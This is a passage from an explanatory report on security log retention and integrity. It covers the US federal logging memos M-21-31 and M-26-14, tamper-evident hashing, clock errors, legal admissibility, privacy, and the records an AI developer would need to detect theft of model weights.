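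Full packet captures were the main exception and had to be kept for only 72 hours. Nextgov's *CISA Tells Agencies What to Prioritize to Meet Cybersecurity Log Mandate* (2023) pointed out that an agency was unlikely to detect a breach that quickly, so the captures were not always worth their cost. Agencies still had to build the systems to make them. In December 2022, CISA advised agencies in a short guide to start with their most valuable systems.

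For cloud services, M-21-31 named particular products, including Microsoft's unified audit log with "Advanced Audit" features, the premium tier that included records of opened mail. OMB put this log at criticality 0, so agencies should have had it by August 2022. The Commerce Department still lacked the premium tier nine months later, at the time of Storm-0558.

### Why 20 of 23 agencies fell short

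The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, checked 23 major civilian agencies against the final deadline. Only the Department of Agriculture, the National Science Foundation and the Small Business Administration had reached EL3 (GAO, 2023). Officials at Agriculture and the Small Business Administration credited work that began before the memo.

The scoring made the other agencies look worse than they were. An agency stayed at EL0 until all its systems met the EL1 requirements, and one official reported that an agency with 98% of the EL1 work done was still at EL0. The tier was also a poor indicator of whether an agency could detect an intrusion. The State and Commerce departments were both at EL0 in August 2023, though only State had held the mail records that exposed Storm-0558.

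Officials at 17 agencies blamed a lack of funding or other resources, and 17 agencies also needed more storage. Twelve had gaps in their technology or old systems that were hard to connect, and eight were short of staff. The two-year schedule made it difficult to secure money in time. One agency estimated it would need more than nine years to finish without enough extra funding for contractors.

One agency was collecting 7 terabytes of logs a day and keeping them for a year. An official estimated that it would have to collect 70 terabytes a day to comply. Another agency was already collecting almost 15 terabytes a day, in more than 13 billion entries.

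GAO recommended that 19 agencies fully implement the logging rules. The only other agency that had missed EL3, the US Agency for International Development, already had a similar recommendation from its own inspector general. According to the status list in GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2023), all 19 recommendations were still open in May 2026, almost three years after the deadline, because none of the agencies had provided enough evidence to close them. Some may have been close to complying.

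### What M-26-14 put in its place

OMB rescinded M-21-31 on 22 May 2026, effective immediately, and issued memorandum M-26-14. In *Ensuring Effective and Efficient Agency Logging and Network Visibility*, OMB director Vought (2026) credited the old rules with improving agencies' basic capabilities, but judged that keeping vast quantities of logs without a clear use was "neither operationally feasible nor cost-effective for most agencies". Federal News Network's *OMB revamps cyber event logging requirements* (2026) adds that agencies had also needed new software, including AI tools, to make sense of the data.

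Agencies must now give priority to two objectives. Continuous event monitoring means watching the network in real time and responding promptly to anything unusual. The other objective, "threat hunting, investigation, response, and forensics", covers the work of establishing what happened after a known or suspected intrusion. At a minimum, an agency's logs must support eleven activities:

1. Determine which identity someone used to perform operations on systems and in applications.
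2. Determine the source and destination of network traffic, with protocols, ports and session details.
3. Identify which items someone accessed, changed or destroyed.
4. Identify actions that change levels of privilege.
5. Identify changes to infrastructure, such as adding or removing a device.
6. Monitor suspicious activity that security tools detect.
7. Monitor and hunt for known signs of compromise.
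8. Monitor and hunt for unusual behaviour by systems or users.
9. Determine how much data an incident affected, and of what types.
10. Determine how an attacker got in and moved between systems.
11. Generate suitable automatic alerts for all of the above.

The list describes results rather than products, so it won't become outdated when Microsoft renames a licence. It is also harder to audit, because an agency can more easily convince itself that its logs would reveal how an attacker got in than that it holds a named log. The second activity includes ports, which M-21-31 required in VPN gateway and firewall records but not in its general minimum for log entries. The third requires data-access logging, which the large cloud providers mostly leave off by default.

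Agencies must keep logs for twelve months after creation, compared with thirty under M-21-31. The logs must be searchable for at least the first six months and retrievable for the full twelve. Staff can use searchable data immediately, while retrievable data may first need preparation, such as moving it out of an archive. Other rules, such as an agency's records schedule, may require it to keep some logs longer.

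None of the eleven activities is about identifying the intruder. That work falls largely to CISA and the FBI, which can compare intrusions across agencies. After a known or suspected compromise of a federal network, agencies must give them logs and related data on request, as far as the law allows. M-21-31 let CISA and the FBI set the timetable and require access in near real time, but agencies now have to meet the requested timetable only "to the greatest extent practicable". The shorter retention period also means that agencies may have deleted relevant logs before a request arrives.

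### Six months or three

M-26-14 includes a maturity model that OMB uses to measure progress. Agencies must reach Level 3 by July 2027, but Level 4 has no deadline.

| Level | Deadline | Searchable for | Retrievable for | Devices in the inventory | Inventoried devices with logs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, initial | 18 December 2026 | No period set | 6 months | 70% | 50% |
| 2, intermediate | 16 February 2027 | No period set | 12 months | 80% | 80% |
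| 3, advanced | 6 July 2027 | 3 months | 12 months | 90% | 90% |
| 4, optimal | None | 6 months | 12 months | 95% | 95% |

The memo sets a minimum of six months of searchable logs for every agency, but this table lists six months only at the top level. An agency can reach Level 3, the highest level it has to reach, with three months. Barmettler (2026), in *CISA's Logging Reference Architecture Is Here and the Clock Just Started*, argues that agencies must still meet the six-month minimum. Barmettler's company sells assessments of compliance with the memo, but the memo's wording supports this interpretation, because OMB wrote that logs "must" be searchable for that long. However, agencies report their progress by maturity level, so one with only three months of searchable logs could still report that it was "advanced". An agency short of money will probably stop at three months.

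The difference matters for espionage because the median case in Mandiant's data would begin about a month before a three-month log does. The older records would still be in the archive, but someone would have to suspect that the intruder got in earlier before restoring them.

As the last two columns of the table show, Level 3 also allows up to 10% of devices to be missing from the inventory and up to 10% of those in it to lack logs. An agency could therefore have usable logs from only 81% of its devices and still count as advanced. The other 19% could include neglected appliances like those the BRICKSTORM intruders used.

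The new scoring is fairer in that agencies report the percentage of their systems at each level, so one old system no longer puts the whole agency at zero. Each system still gets the lowest of its scores on the model's five elements.

### CISA's Logging Reference Architecture

OMB gave CISA 90 days to write guidance on how agencies should build their logging, and CISA published the Logging Reference Architecture on the last day, 20 August 2026. The guidance does not prescribe products. According to Barmettler, agencies should start from the results their logs have to support, then decide what data to collect, how to move and protect it, and how to test that it is usable. Zorz (2026), in *CISA's logging guidance works beyond government*, notes that the guidance includes two checklists, one for designing a logging plan and one for checking whether the plan works in practice, and that private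 companies can also use them.

CISA treats the choice between searchable, retrievable and immutable storage as one of an agency's most important decisions. Records for daily monitoring and hunting need fast, expensive storage. Records that investigators need only to reconstruct an intrusion can go in cheaper storage. Some records may become evidence, so they also need immutable storage, where nobody can alter them.

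The guidance warns agencies against using a SIEM, the platform that searches logs and raises alerts, as the main store for all their records. This gets expensive as the volume grows, and a SIEM usually converts incoming records to a standard format, which can lose details. For example, a VPN gateway may begin to include source ports after a software update, and a SIEM that does not recognise the new field may drop it. An agency that keeps only the SIEM's version then loses the source port of every later connection, and may discover this only when the FBI asks for the data. An agency that also keeps the original records can convert them again. M-21-31 had already required agencies to be able to replay the original log.

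CISA also cautions that an agency may connect a log source and still be unable to use it in an investigation. The records may arrive too late, lack important fields or have unreliable timestamps, or the agency may have kept only summaries. Centralising the logs does not solve these problems, and can add to them if the central store delays the data or removes its context. If an agency uses AI to analyse its logs, it should treat the output as derived data and preserve the link to the original record, so that someone can check or challenge the result.

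### Deadlines and early progress

The publication of the architecture started the deadlines in M-26-14. Agencies had 90 days to send OMB and CISA a logging plan, and CISA supplied a template. *CISA Issues Logging Reference Architecture* (Edwards, 2026) reported that the plans were due on 18 November 2026. By early December, neither OMB nor CISA appeared to have published how many agencies had submitted plans, and the first maturity deadline was still two weeks away. GAO was waiting to confirm what agencies had done under the new memo before updating its 19 open recommendations.

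Some agencies may not reach Level 3 on time. Officials had complained that two years was too short to secure money for M-21-31, and they now have 320 days from the publication of the architecture. They have less to do and can build on their work under the old rules, but many of the same constraints remain. GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2026), an audit of a separate security programme, found that 17 of 22 civilian agencies had not fully followed federal guidance in their plans for zero trust networks. Their officials again cited limited staffing and funding.

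### What the extra months cost

OMB's memo does not break down the cost of the old rules, so it is unclear how much of it came from keeping logs for thirty months. A rough calculation can separate the cost of retention from the cost of collecting more data. Once an agency has been logging for the full retention period, its monthly storage bill is:

terabytes logged per month × (months searchable × searchable price + months archived × archive price)

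The agency that would have had to collect 70 terabytes a day would have collected 2,100 in a 30-day month. This example assumes that each terabyte costs $100 a month to keep searchable or $5 a month to keep in an archive. These are round figures for illustration, since real prices vary by provider and service, and they exclude staff and any fees for taking in or restoring data.

| Policy | Months searchable | Further months archived | Storage cost per year |
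|---|---|---|---|
| M-21-31 | 12 | 18 | $32.5 million |
| M-26-14, stated minimum | 6 | 6 | $15.9 million |
| M-26-14, Level 3 | 3 | 9 | $8.7 million |
| Six months searchable, thirty months in total | 6 | 24 | $18.1 million |

At these prices, the new minimum saves the agency $16.6 million a year. About $14.4 million comes from halving the time that logs stay searchable, and only $2.3 million comes from deleting them after twelve months instead of thirty, so OMB could have allowed most of the saving while still requiring agencies to keep logs for thirty months.

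The added cost of extending the new minimum to thirty months depends on the price of archived storage relative to searchable storage. The storage bill rises by 14% if searchable storage costs 20 times as much as archived storage, and by 50% if it costs five times as much. Fees for taking in data would not change the comparison, because the agency pays them once per record however long it keeps the record.

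The volume of data affects cost more than any of these choices. If the same agency had stayed at 7 terabytes a day, thirty months of retention under M-21-31 would have cost about $3.3 million a year. OMB's decision to let agencies choose, based on risk, what to collect beyond the minimum could therefore save more than the shorter retention period.

### Whether twelve months is enough

The case for the change is that only three of 23 agencies had met the thirty-month rule by the deadline. If most agencies keep twelve months of usable logs, investigators will be better off than they were under the old rule. Agencies were also short of analysts, and money spent storing logs that nobody can examine might be better spent hiring more analysts.

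But the twelve-month retention period conflicts with the memo's own list of activities, which requires agencies to be able to determine how an attacker got in. An agency that deletes its logs after a year usually cannot do that for an intrusion that lasted longer. In the BRICKSTORM case that CISA investigated, such an agency would have lost its logs from at least the first 145 days. CISA had published that case in 2025, so OMB could have taken it into account.

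Both memos also set nearly the same retention period for every kind of log, which is a weakness because keeping only the smaller records longer would be cheap. If sign-ins, VPN connections and account changes made up 5% of the 70 terabytes, keeping them in the archive for another 18 months would cost about $113,000 a year at the prices above, less than 1% of the agency's storage bill under the new minimum.

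Agencies may keep logs for longer than twelve months, which is only a minimum. OMB told CISA to include recommendations for longer retention in the architecture, and Barmettler says a logging plan should record decisions to go beyond the minimum. An agency that foreign spies are likely to target has good reason to keep its sign-in and administrative records longer, even if it deletes everything else after a year.

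## Keeping records complete, unaltered and admissible

An intruder with administrator rights on a machine can delete or alter its logs. The crudest method is to clear them, but Windows then records that someone cleared the security log. More careful intruders remove only their own entries, stop the logging service, or add a firewall rule that keeps records from leaving the machine. They can also change the settings so that the machine stops recording the events that matter but still records ordinary ones, so the log looks normal.

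Insiders can do the same kind of damage. Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust in England temporarily lost a file with details of hundreds of maternity cases. Police concluded that someone had most likely deleted it deliberately but could not identify the person, according to the BBC's *NHS baby data loss 'likely intentional or malicious'*.

### Moving records out of the intruder's reach

The basic defence, which Tan recommended in 2001, is to send each record to another machine as soon as the system writes it. The records sent before an intruder takes control often include traces of the break-in. Many systems still send log messages over UDP, which does not confirm delivery, so a busy network can drop records without anyone noticing. An encrypted connection with acknowledgements avoids most such losses and makes it harder for someone on the network to insert false records.

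The receiving server needs separate administrators and its own accounts. If it belongs to the same Windows domain as everything else, an intruder who copies the domain's password database, as the BRICKSTORM intruders did, can probably log in to it. The machines that send it logs should be able to add records but not read or delete them.

The person who runs the log store can still make a mistake or lose a password. Write-once storage prevents anyone from changing or deleting a record before a set date. In the strictest mode of Amazon's version, Object Lock, even the account's owner cannot shorten the period, and the only way to delete a record early is to close the whole account. A weaker mode lets chosen users override the lock, which is convenient after an error but gives an intruder another set of credentials to look for.

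Protected storage cannot preserve records that never arrive, so the store should raise an alarm when a source goes quiet. But quiet periods can also occur by chance. If a server sends an average of six records an hour at random times, the chance that it sends none in a given hour is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. A company with 1,000 such servers would get two or three false alarms every hour if it set the alarm for an hour of silence. The regular heartbeat that the NCSC wants from appliances solves this, because a server that should report every minute and misses ten reports in a row almost certainly has a fault or an intruder. A heartbeat can continue while other records disappear, so it is also worth generating harmless test events, such as a failed login to a dummy account, and checking that they reach the store.

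### Hash chains and Merkle trees

A tamper-evident log lets someone detect changes but does not prevent them. It uses a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short fingerprint called a hash. SHA-256, a common choice, produces a 256-bit hash. Changing one letter of the input produces a very different hash, and nobody has published a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.

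In a hash chain, each hash covers the current record and the previous hash:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || m(i))

Here m(i) is record number i, h(0) is an agreed starting value, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose the engineering firm's central log had four entries from the intrusion, and the intruder later edited the second to blame an employee named Patel. The hashes below are invented and shortened to four characters.

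| i | Record m(i) | Original h(i) | h(i) after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:14 ortega connected to the VPN | 7c1e | 7c1e |
| 2 | 02:19 ortega (edited to patel) logged on to BUILD-02 | b09a | 42d7 |
| 3 | 02:31 svc-backup took on ArchiveReader | 15f3 | e86c |
| 4 | 02:33 hull-0001.dwg read | d4a8 | 903b |

The edit changes the second hash and every hash after it. If the intruder leaves the old hashes in place, anyone who recomputes the chain will find the first mismatch at record 2. A cleverer intruder would replace them with the values in the last column, which are consistent with each other. The firm can detect that only if it has kept a trusted copy of a later hash, such as d4a8, where the intruder cannot reach it. It also needs that copy to detect a shortened log, because the first three records form a valid chain without the fourth.

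Checking one old record against the latest trusted hash means recomputing every hash in between. A Merkle tree avoids this by combining the hashes in pairs. For the same four records:

a = H(m(1)), b = H(m(2)), c = H(m(3)), d = H(m(4))

p = H(a || b), q = H(c || d)

R = H(p || q)

The firm stores the top value, R, in a safe place. To prove that record 3 was in the log (a proof of inclusion), it supplies the record with d and p. The person checking computes c from the record, then q from c and d, then R from p and q, and compares the result with the stored R. The edit to record 2 would change b, p and R but leave a, c, d and q alone, so a comparison with the original tree would identify the altered record.

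Proving that a record is in a log of n records takes about log₂(n) hashes. The federal agency that collected more than 13 billion entries a day would need 34 hashes, or 1,088 bytes, to prove that one of them was in that day's log. Kelsey and Schneier (1999) also set out to reduce the data needed to check logs over slow connections, in *Minimizing Bandwidth for Remote Access to Cryptographically Protected Audit Logs*. The proof also lets the firm prove one record to a court without handing over the others.

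Commercial services already use these methods. AWS can produce an hourly file containing the hashes of the CloudTrail logs it has delivered, sign that file and link it to the previous hour's file. The 2021 federal rules also required agencies to verify their logs cryptographically.

Hashes cannot establish that a record was true when the system wrote it. If a compromised program writes a false entry, the hash chain preserves it. Hashes also cannot reveal events that were never logged. Numbering the entries exposes later deletions, but if someone switches logging off for an hour, the next entry takes the next number and the sequence shows no gap.

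### Protecting the entries made before a break-in

Some machines connect to a trusted server only occasionally and may write thousands of entries between connections. An intruder who took over such a machine could rewrite every entry made since the last trusted hash. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) describes a way to protect those entries that needs little computation.

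The machine starts with a secret key, A(1), which the trusted server also holds. For each entry it computes a message authentication code (MAC), a fingerprint that only someone with the key can produce. It then derives the next key and erases the old one. In simplified form:

Z(i) = MAC(A(i), h(i))

A(i+1) = H(A(i))

An intruder who gains access just before entry 5,000 finds the key A(5000) but cannot reverse the hash function to recover A(4999). The machine also encrypts each entry with a key derived from A(i), so the intruder cannot read the earlier entries or forge replacements. The trusted server still has A(1), so it can compute every later key and check the whole log.

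The intruder can still delete the last 200 entries. They cannot forge valid replacements, so the valid log ends 200 entries early, but the server can detect this only if it has information showing that the log should have continued. The scheme also depends on the machine erasing every copy of its old keys. A snapshot of a virtual server taken last month contains last month's key, and an intruder who obtained it could rewrite every entry made since then.

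In an email quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (Travis H., 2006), Kelsey acknowledged a more basic limit, that the scheme works only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes the log. He also credited Jason Holt with an extension that uses digital signatures, which Kelsey considered far more practical. Signatures let anyone check the log using a public key, whereas anyone who can check a log protected by a MAC can also forge it. This matters in a legal dispute because the victim may hold the MAC keys.

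### Clock errors and late records

Hashes fix the order of entries within one log, but investigators need accurate clocks to order events from different machines. In Lin's example of the deleted salary spreadsheet, suppose a malicious attachment opens on Susan's computer at 17:02:10 and deletes the file on Bill's computer at 17:03:00. If Bill's clock is four minutes slow, his computer records the deletion at 16:59:00. The deletion then seems to have happened three minutes before the attachment opened, so the attachment seems not to have caused it, and suspicion falls on Susan.

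If each clock has a known maximum error, e, investigators can be sure of the order of events A and B only when

|t(A) − t(B)| > e(A) + e(B)

Two clocks that may each be wrong by two minutes cannot settle the order of events recorded three minutes apart.

Computers usually correct their clocks with the Network Time Protocol. A computer notes when it sends a request (t1) and receives the reply (t4), and the time server supplies the times when it received the request (t2) and replied (t3). The computer's error is then

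offset = ((t2 − t1) + (t3 − t4)) / 2

This assumes that the messages take equally long in each direction. If they do not, the estimate is wrong by at most half their total travel time, usually a small fraction of a second. A clock error of several minutes therefore suggests that synchronisation has failed or that someone has changed the clock. Investigators should record the error before anyone corrects the clock, because they will need it to adjust the times of older entries.

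Cloud records can have accurate times and still arrive late. AWS usually delivers CloudTrail records within about five minutes, while Microsoft's audit records for email and file sharing often take 60 to 90 minutes. An alert that checks only the last five minutes of events will miss a record that arrives an hour afterwards. A company that exports its logs the moment it detects an intruder may be missing records of the intruder's last hour, so it should export them again later. Investigators have to sort records by the time of the event, because sorting by time of arrival can put an effect before its cause.

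Microsoft (2026) warns that Entra may limit large queries for sign-in and audit logs, leaving the administrator with no results. An investigator who did not know this could conclude that nobody had signed in. Microsoft recommends searching shorter periods or streaming the logs to a separate workspace.

### Records lost without an attacker

Ordinary mistakes destroy records too. On 18 August 2026, staff at the Nottingham trust were copying a radiotherapy database for reporting. They reused a script from another system but left one setting unchanged, and it overwrote the trust's old maternity records, which covered women and babies treated between September 2011 and November 2022. According to the trust's statement, reported in *The backup that saved the data and lost the evidence* (Heaton, 2026), staff escalated the error within minutes and the trust restored the notes, observations and test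 results needed for care.

The trust could not fully restore the history of who had viewed the records. In most cases it may be unable to confirm whether someone looked at a particular record during those 11 years. Police are assessing the effect on Operation Perth, their investigation into deaths and serious injuries among mothers and babies at the trust's hospitals. According to Monitor's *Bolnišnica si je pobrisala desetletje izvidov* (2026), the clinical content came from an old backup. Heaton points out that applications often store access history separately from the data, and that companies testing their backups tend to check only whether the data is restored. A useful test would also check whether the company can still tell who opened a given file last March.

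Customers could not have prevented Microsoft's loss of security logs in September 2024. A faulty fix for another log-collection problem caused a fault in the internal monitoring agents that collect logs from Microsoft's services, leaving customers with incomplete records. Petri's *Microsoft Loses Over Two Weeks of Security Logs for Cloud Services* dates the fault from 2 to 19 September, though SC Media's *Microsoft customer security logs misplaced due to vulnerability* reports disruption into early October. The affected services included Entra and Sentinel, Microsoft's SIEM.

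The loss was partial, and Microsoft said a security compromise did not cause it. According to Ferreira's *Multiple Services*, the company noticed the fault on 5 September, but its temporary workaround delayed some logs. Microsoft said it had told all affected customers, but Cybersecurity Dive reported that the security researcher Kevin Beaumont knew of two that had lost data and had not been told. Forwarding would not have saved these records, because they never reached the customers. But a customer with its own log store could have noticed the drop in volume. Mitiga's *How missing logs impact cloud security* recommends this check to anyone who has not received a notice.

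A later fault lasted much longer, from 17 February to 17 November 2025. During that time, some Entra sign-ins failed to reach Defender for Cloud Apps, a Microsoft product that looks for suspicious activity. Microsoft disclosed this on 16 March 2026, three and a half months after deploying a fix, according to Office 365 for IT Pros' *New Microsoft Defender Revelation Reopens Troubling Quality Questions* (2026). Microsoft said the data had always been available elsewhere, including in Entra's own portal. But Entra keeps sign-ins for 30 days at most, so it had deleted all the affected records by the time of the disclosure. The 180-day Microsoft 365 audit log went back only to mid-September 2025. Customers who had not exported their logs or paid for longer retention could therefore recheck at most the last two of the nine months.

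### Preservation, custody and the courts

Once a company expects a lawsuit, it has to suspend the routine deletion of relevant records. Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure applies if a party fails to take reasonable steps to preserve electronic records and nobody can restore or replace them. If the loss harms the other side, the court can order measures to repair the harm. It can tell a jury to presume that the missing records were unfavourable only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. A company that deletes every log after twelve months is therefore fairly safe if nobody had reason to anticipate a case, but it takes a serious risk if it discovers an intrusion and lets the deletion continue. Courts can also override a deletion schedule with a preservation order, as one did in 2025 when it ordered OpenAI to keep users' chats.

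Investigators often need records that someone else holds. Under section 2703(f) of title 18 of the US Code, a government agency can require a communications or cloud provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and can extend this by another 90. The agency doesn't need a judge's approval to do this, but it still needs a subpoena, court order or warrant to obtain the records. For evidence abroad, members of the Budapest Convention on cybercrime can ask each other to preserve data for at least 60 days while they prepare a formal request. These powers reduce the risk that logs will be deleted before investigators can obtain them, but they don't help if the provider has already deleted the logs.

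The chain of custody begins when someone collects a record. An employee of the engineering firm who exports the data-access log should write down their name, the account they used, the exact query, its date range and time zone, the time of the export, and the hash of the resulting file. Each person who later receives the file recomputes the hash and signs for the file, and analysts work on copies. A matching hash proves that nobody has changed the file since the export, but the intruder may have altered the log in the months before, if it was stored on a machine they controlled.

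Internal audit checks in the police investigation Operation Perth revealed that a member of staff had altered or deleted data in the investigation system, according to Mondaq's *Data breach in Nottingham maternity investigation*. The force said it had found and reversed every change, and that the person had not acted dishonestly or maliciously, West Bridgford Wire reported. Without a record of the changes, the force could have offered the families little more than an assurance.

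To use a log as evidence in a US federal court, a party must authenticate it by offering enough evidence for a jury to find that the log is what the party claims. Under Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the party can do this by showing that the process or system behind the log produces an accurate result. For example, an engineer might testify about how the VPN gateway records a login and where it gets the time. Since December 2017, a qualified person has been able to certify this in writing instead of testifying. Rule 902(13) covers records that a system generates, and Rule 902(14) covers copies that someone has verified, usually by comparing hashes. The party must notify the other side, which can still object.

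The rule against hearsay concerns statements made by people, so it is less of an obstacle for records that a machine generates. In *United States v. Lizarraga-Tirado* (2015), a federal appeals court held that a map pin was not hearsay if Google Earth had placed it automatically from coordinates. The same reasoning fits an automatic sign-in entry but not an analyst's typed comment on it, which would normally have to qualify as a record made in the regular course of business.

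Courts seldom exclude a log merely because someone could have tampered with it. In *United States v. Bonallo* (1988), a bank programmer accused of cash-machine fraud objected that someone could have altered the bank's computer records. The appeals court held that this possibility alone did not make them untrustworthy. Judges also usually admit records with gaps in the chain of custody and let the jury decide how much weight they deserve. Hash chains and custody notes are therefore most useful for persuading a jury and for answering a defendant who has evidence that a record was changed.

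Most intrusions never reach a trial, but the victim must still decide whom to notify. In *Forensic Artifacts Play Legal Role in Cyber Incident Response*, Salour, Mirza and colleagues (2022) point out that a company with incomplete email logs may face lawsuits or trouble with regulators whether it warns everyone or nobody. They sensibly want lawyers to help decide which logs to keep, a decision security teams usually make alone.

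### The privacy objection to long retention

Most of these records describe employees. Sign-in times show when people work, source addresses show roughly where they are, and DNS queries may reveal an illness or a search for another job. A company may collect them to catch spies and later use them to find out who has been talking to a union or a journalist. Longer retention makes such uses more tempting and gives an intruder more to steal.

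This objection has a basis in European law. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect no more personal data than their purpose needs and to keep it no longer than necessary. In 2024 Italy's data protection authority advised that employers should normally keep the metadata of staff email, such as senders, recipients and times, for no more than 21 days. An employer that deleted this metadata after 21 days would lose the records from the first 101 days of the median espionage case in Mandiant's data.

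The GDPR also recognises network security as a legitimate reason to process personal data, so an employer can defend longer retention if it can explain why it needs each type of record. Keeping less personal data makes retention easier to defend. Some of the most intrusive records, such as packet captures and DNS queries, are also among the bulkiest, so deleting them early saves money too. Sign-ins and administrative changes reveal less about a person's private life and are worth keeping for the eighteen months suggested above. It is harder to decide how long to keep data-access logs, because they are revealing but essential for establishing what a thief took.

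Restricting access to records protects against misuse better than deleting them does. The company can replace names with codes and have someone outside the security team hold the list that matches codes to names. Analysts would have to give a reason to see a name, and a separate log would record every search. This slows an investigation a little, and an analyst may still recognise a colleague from a pattern of activity, but it makes casual snooping much riskier.

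Access logs can also protect privacy. Nottingham University Hospitals NHS Trust investigated staff who had viewed the medical records of three people killed in a 2023 attack in the city. It dismissed 11 and took action against 14 others, according to its *Nottingham Hospitals confirms first outcomes of inappropriate access investigations*. Without access logs, the trust would have struggled to identify these staff.

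The same investigation also affected staff who had done nothing wrong. *Third Statement of Dr Shehmar* (Shehmar, 2026) reported on 142 completed reviews in one group of staff. The trust judged that 81 had opened the records legitimately and sent 61 to formal investigation. The log could show that all 142 had accessed the records, but not why. *Second Statement of Dr Shehmar* (Shehmar, 2026) also reported concern about whether the trust had all the relevant audit data. Such gaps would favour anyone whose access was missing from the log.

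Deleting personal data on time can conflict with keeping a log tamper-evident, because removing a record from a simple hash chain makes it impossible to recompute the later hashes. The solution is to chain the hash of each record instead of the record itself:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || H(m(i)))

The company can then delete m(i), keep H(m(i)), and still verify the rest of the chain. But a short entry such as "ortega logged on at 02:19" is easy to guess, and anyone could test the guess against the remaining hash. So the system should add a long random value to each record before hashing it, and delete that value along with the record.

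## Weight theft: what an AI developer would need to have recorded

A model's weights are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy can run the model. The weights of a large model fill terabytes, so a thief needs time and network capacity to move them, unlike the tiny key that Storm-0558 took from Microsoft. Microsoft could also make that key useless by blocking it, but a developer has no way to revoke a stolen copy of the weights.

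The developer also keeps many copies of the weights and reads them throughout the day. Training saves a checkpoint, a snapshot of the unfinished model, at regular intervals, and each group of servers that answers users' requests loads the weights when it starts. A thief's full read of the weights therefore does not stand out among the routine ones in the data-access log.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, explains why weights are worth stealing. It cites training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, but estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). A thief avoids the training cost and can use the model without the developer monitoring it. The harm can last for years, until freely available models can do the same things.

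### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting unpatched software to bribery and armed break-ins. It then described five security levels, each meant to stop a more capable attacker than the last, and the measures needed at each. Every level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attacker it should usually stop | Main logging and monitoring measures |
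|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Log which account accessed the weights and when |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Record all sensitive interactions in a store that nobody can edit; track copies of the weights; log visitors to data centres |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Sample communications by hand; detect anomalies automatically; record every authorised copy of the full weights |
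| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Protect logs with one-way hardware; raise an alert on any communication outside known patterns; record all physical access |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Isolate the network completely, with several people reviewing anything that leaves |

An SL1 log could show that an account opened the weights on a certain night, but not necessarily how much it read or where the data went. An SL4 log would be much harder to destroy, because a one-way link sends the records to a separate network. But RAND sets no retention period for logs at the first four levels, so a developer could follow the measures for those levels and still delete the evidence after 90 days.

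RAND also suggests honeypots at SL3, such as a fake copy of the weights on a server that no employee has reason to use. Many of its experts thought honeypots ineffective. But they help an investigator in the same way as the consumer key in the Storm-0558 case, because almost any access to a honeypot is hostile.

In 2024 RAND considered SL5 impossible to achieve at the time, but by August 2026 it had changed its position on data centers that only run trained models. Its *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) concludes that developers could build them to SL5 with proven technology. These data centers would have limited connectivity, fixed software and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends them for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. Most commercial models will presumably stay on more open systems.

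The SL5 Task Force, a separate group of engineers and security staff, is drafting a standard for the top level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes keeping weights in "enclaves", isolated networks that run only approved and signed code. This first draft concentrates on things that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. It covers ten families of security controls but not the family for audit logs, so developers would have to take those controls from existing government standards.

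Developers are some way from this. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving to SL3, with a few starting on SL4, but acknowledged that no public information confirms this.

Weights are easier to monitor than research ideas because a developer can keep them on a small number of servers and log every read. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends RAND's security levels to the techniques behind a model, which are harder to monitor because they exist in code, documents, people's heads and conversations that can't all be logged.

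### A map of the records

A thief could take the weights from any of the several places they pass through between training and use. For each place, the table lists the records that would show a theft and the main way a thief could avoid appearing in them.

| Place | Records to keep | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Training cluster | Creation, copying and deletion of every checkpoint; administrator sessions | Copying by an approved training program that someone has altered |
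| Weight storage | File reads, with account, machine and number of bytes; every release of a decryption key | Weights taken from a server's memory |
| Inference servers | Hardware attestation; programs run; administrator sessions | A physical attack on the chips |
| Network boundary | Outbound data by source and destination | A disk carried out of the building |
| Staff machines | Programs run, uploads and attached drives | Use of a personal device |
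| Buildings | Badge use, visitors, video and the movement of disks | An insider with a good reason to be there |

A late checkpoint may be almost as capable as the final model, and a long training run produces many checkpoints. Training clusters are still easy to neglect because the model isn't finished. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* recommends protecting checkpoint storage as a high-privilege system.

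It gives similar advice about management controllers, small separate computers that let administrators restart or reinstall a server remotely. EDR runs on the server's main operating system, so it may record nothing that an intruder does through the controller. The developer therefore needs the controllers' own session logs, as BRICKSTORM's victims needed the logs from vCenter.

For stored weights, the release of a decryption key is probably the most useful single record. RAND's SL2 requires developers to encrypt weights and keep the keys in a key management system. A thief who copies the encrypted files without a key can't use them, so investigators can use the key log to tell harmless copying from a real loss. Each entry should include the model version, the account, the machine and the job that needed the key. The log is much less informative if servers keep keys for weeks, or if one key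 opens every model the developer has.

File-read records should include the number of bytes read as well as the number of files. RAND points out that a program that reads a single weight is harmless if run once but can extract the whole model if run often enough. A running total of the bytes each account reads would expose this.

The weights are most exposed on inference servers, because the chips need them unencrypted to compute with them. Hardware attestation helps establish what each machine was running. As the machine starts, it measures its firmware and software, and a key built into the chip signs the result. The key management system can then refuse to release a decryption key to any machine whose measurements are wrong. If the developer stores the signed measurements alongside the key log, investigators can tell which chip received the weights and what software it had started.

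But attestation does not rule out theft by approved software. Thiergart and colleagues warn that someone could extract data by combining operations that are each authorised, and that current chips have no defence against this. Memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell chips also depends on the server's main processor. Makers of commercial chips do not claim that their chips can withstand physical attack.

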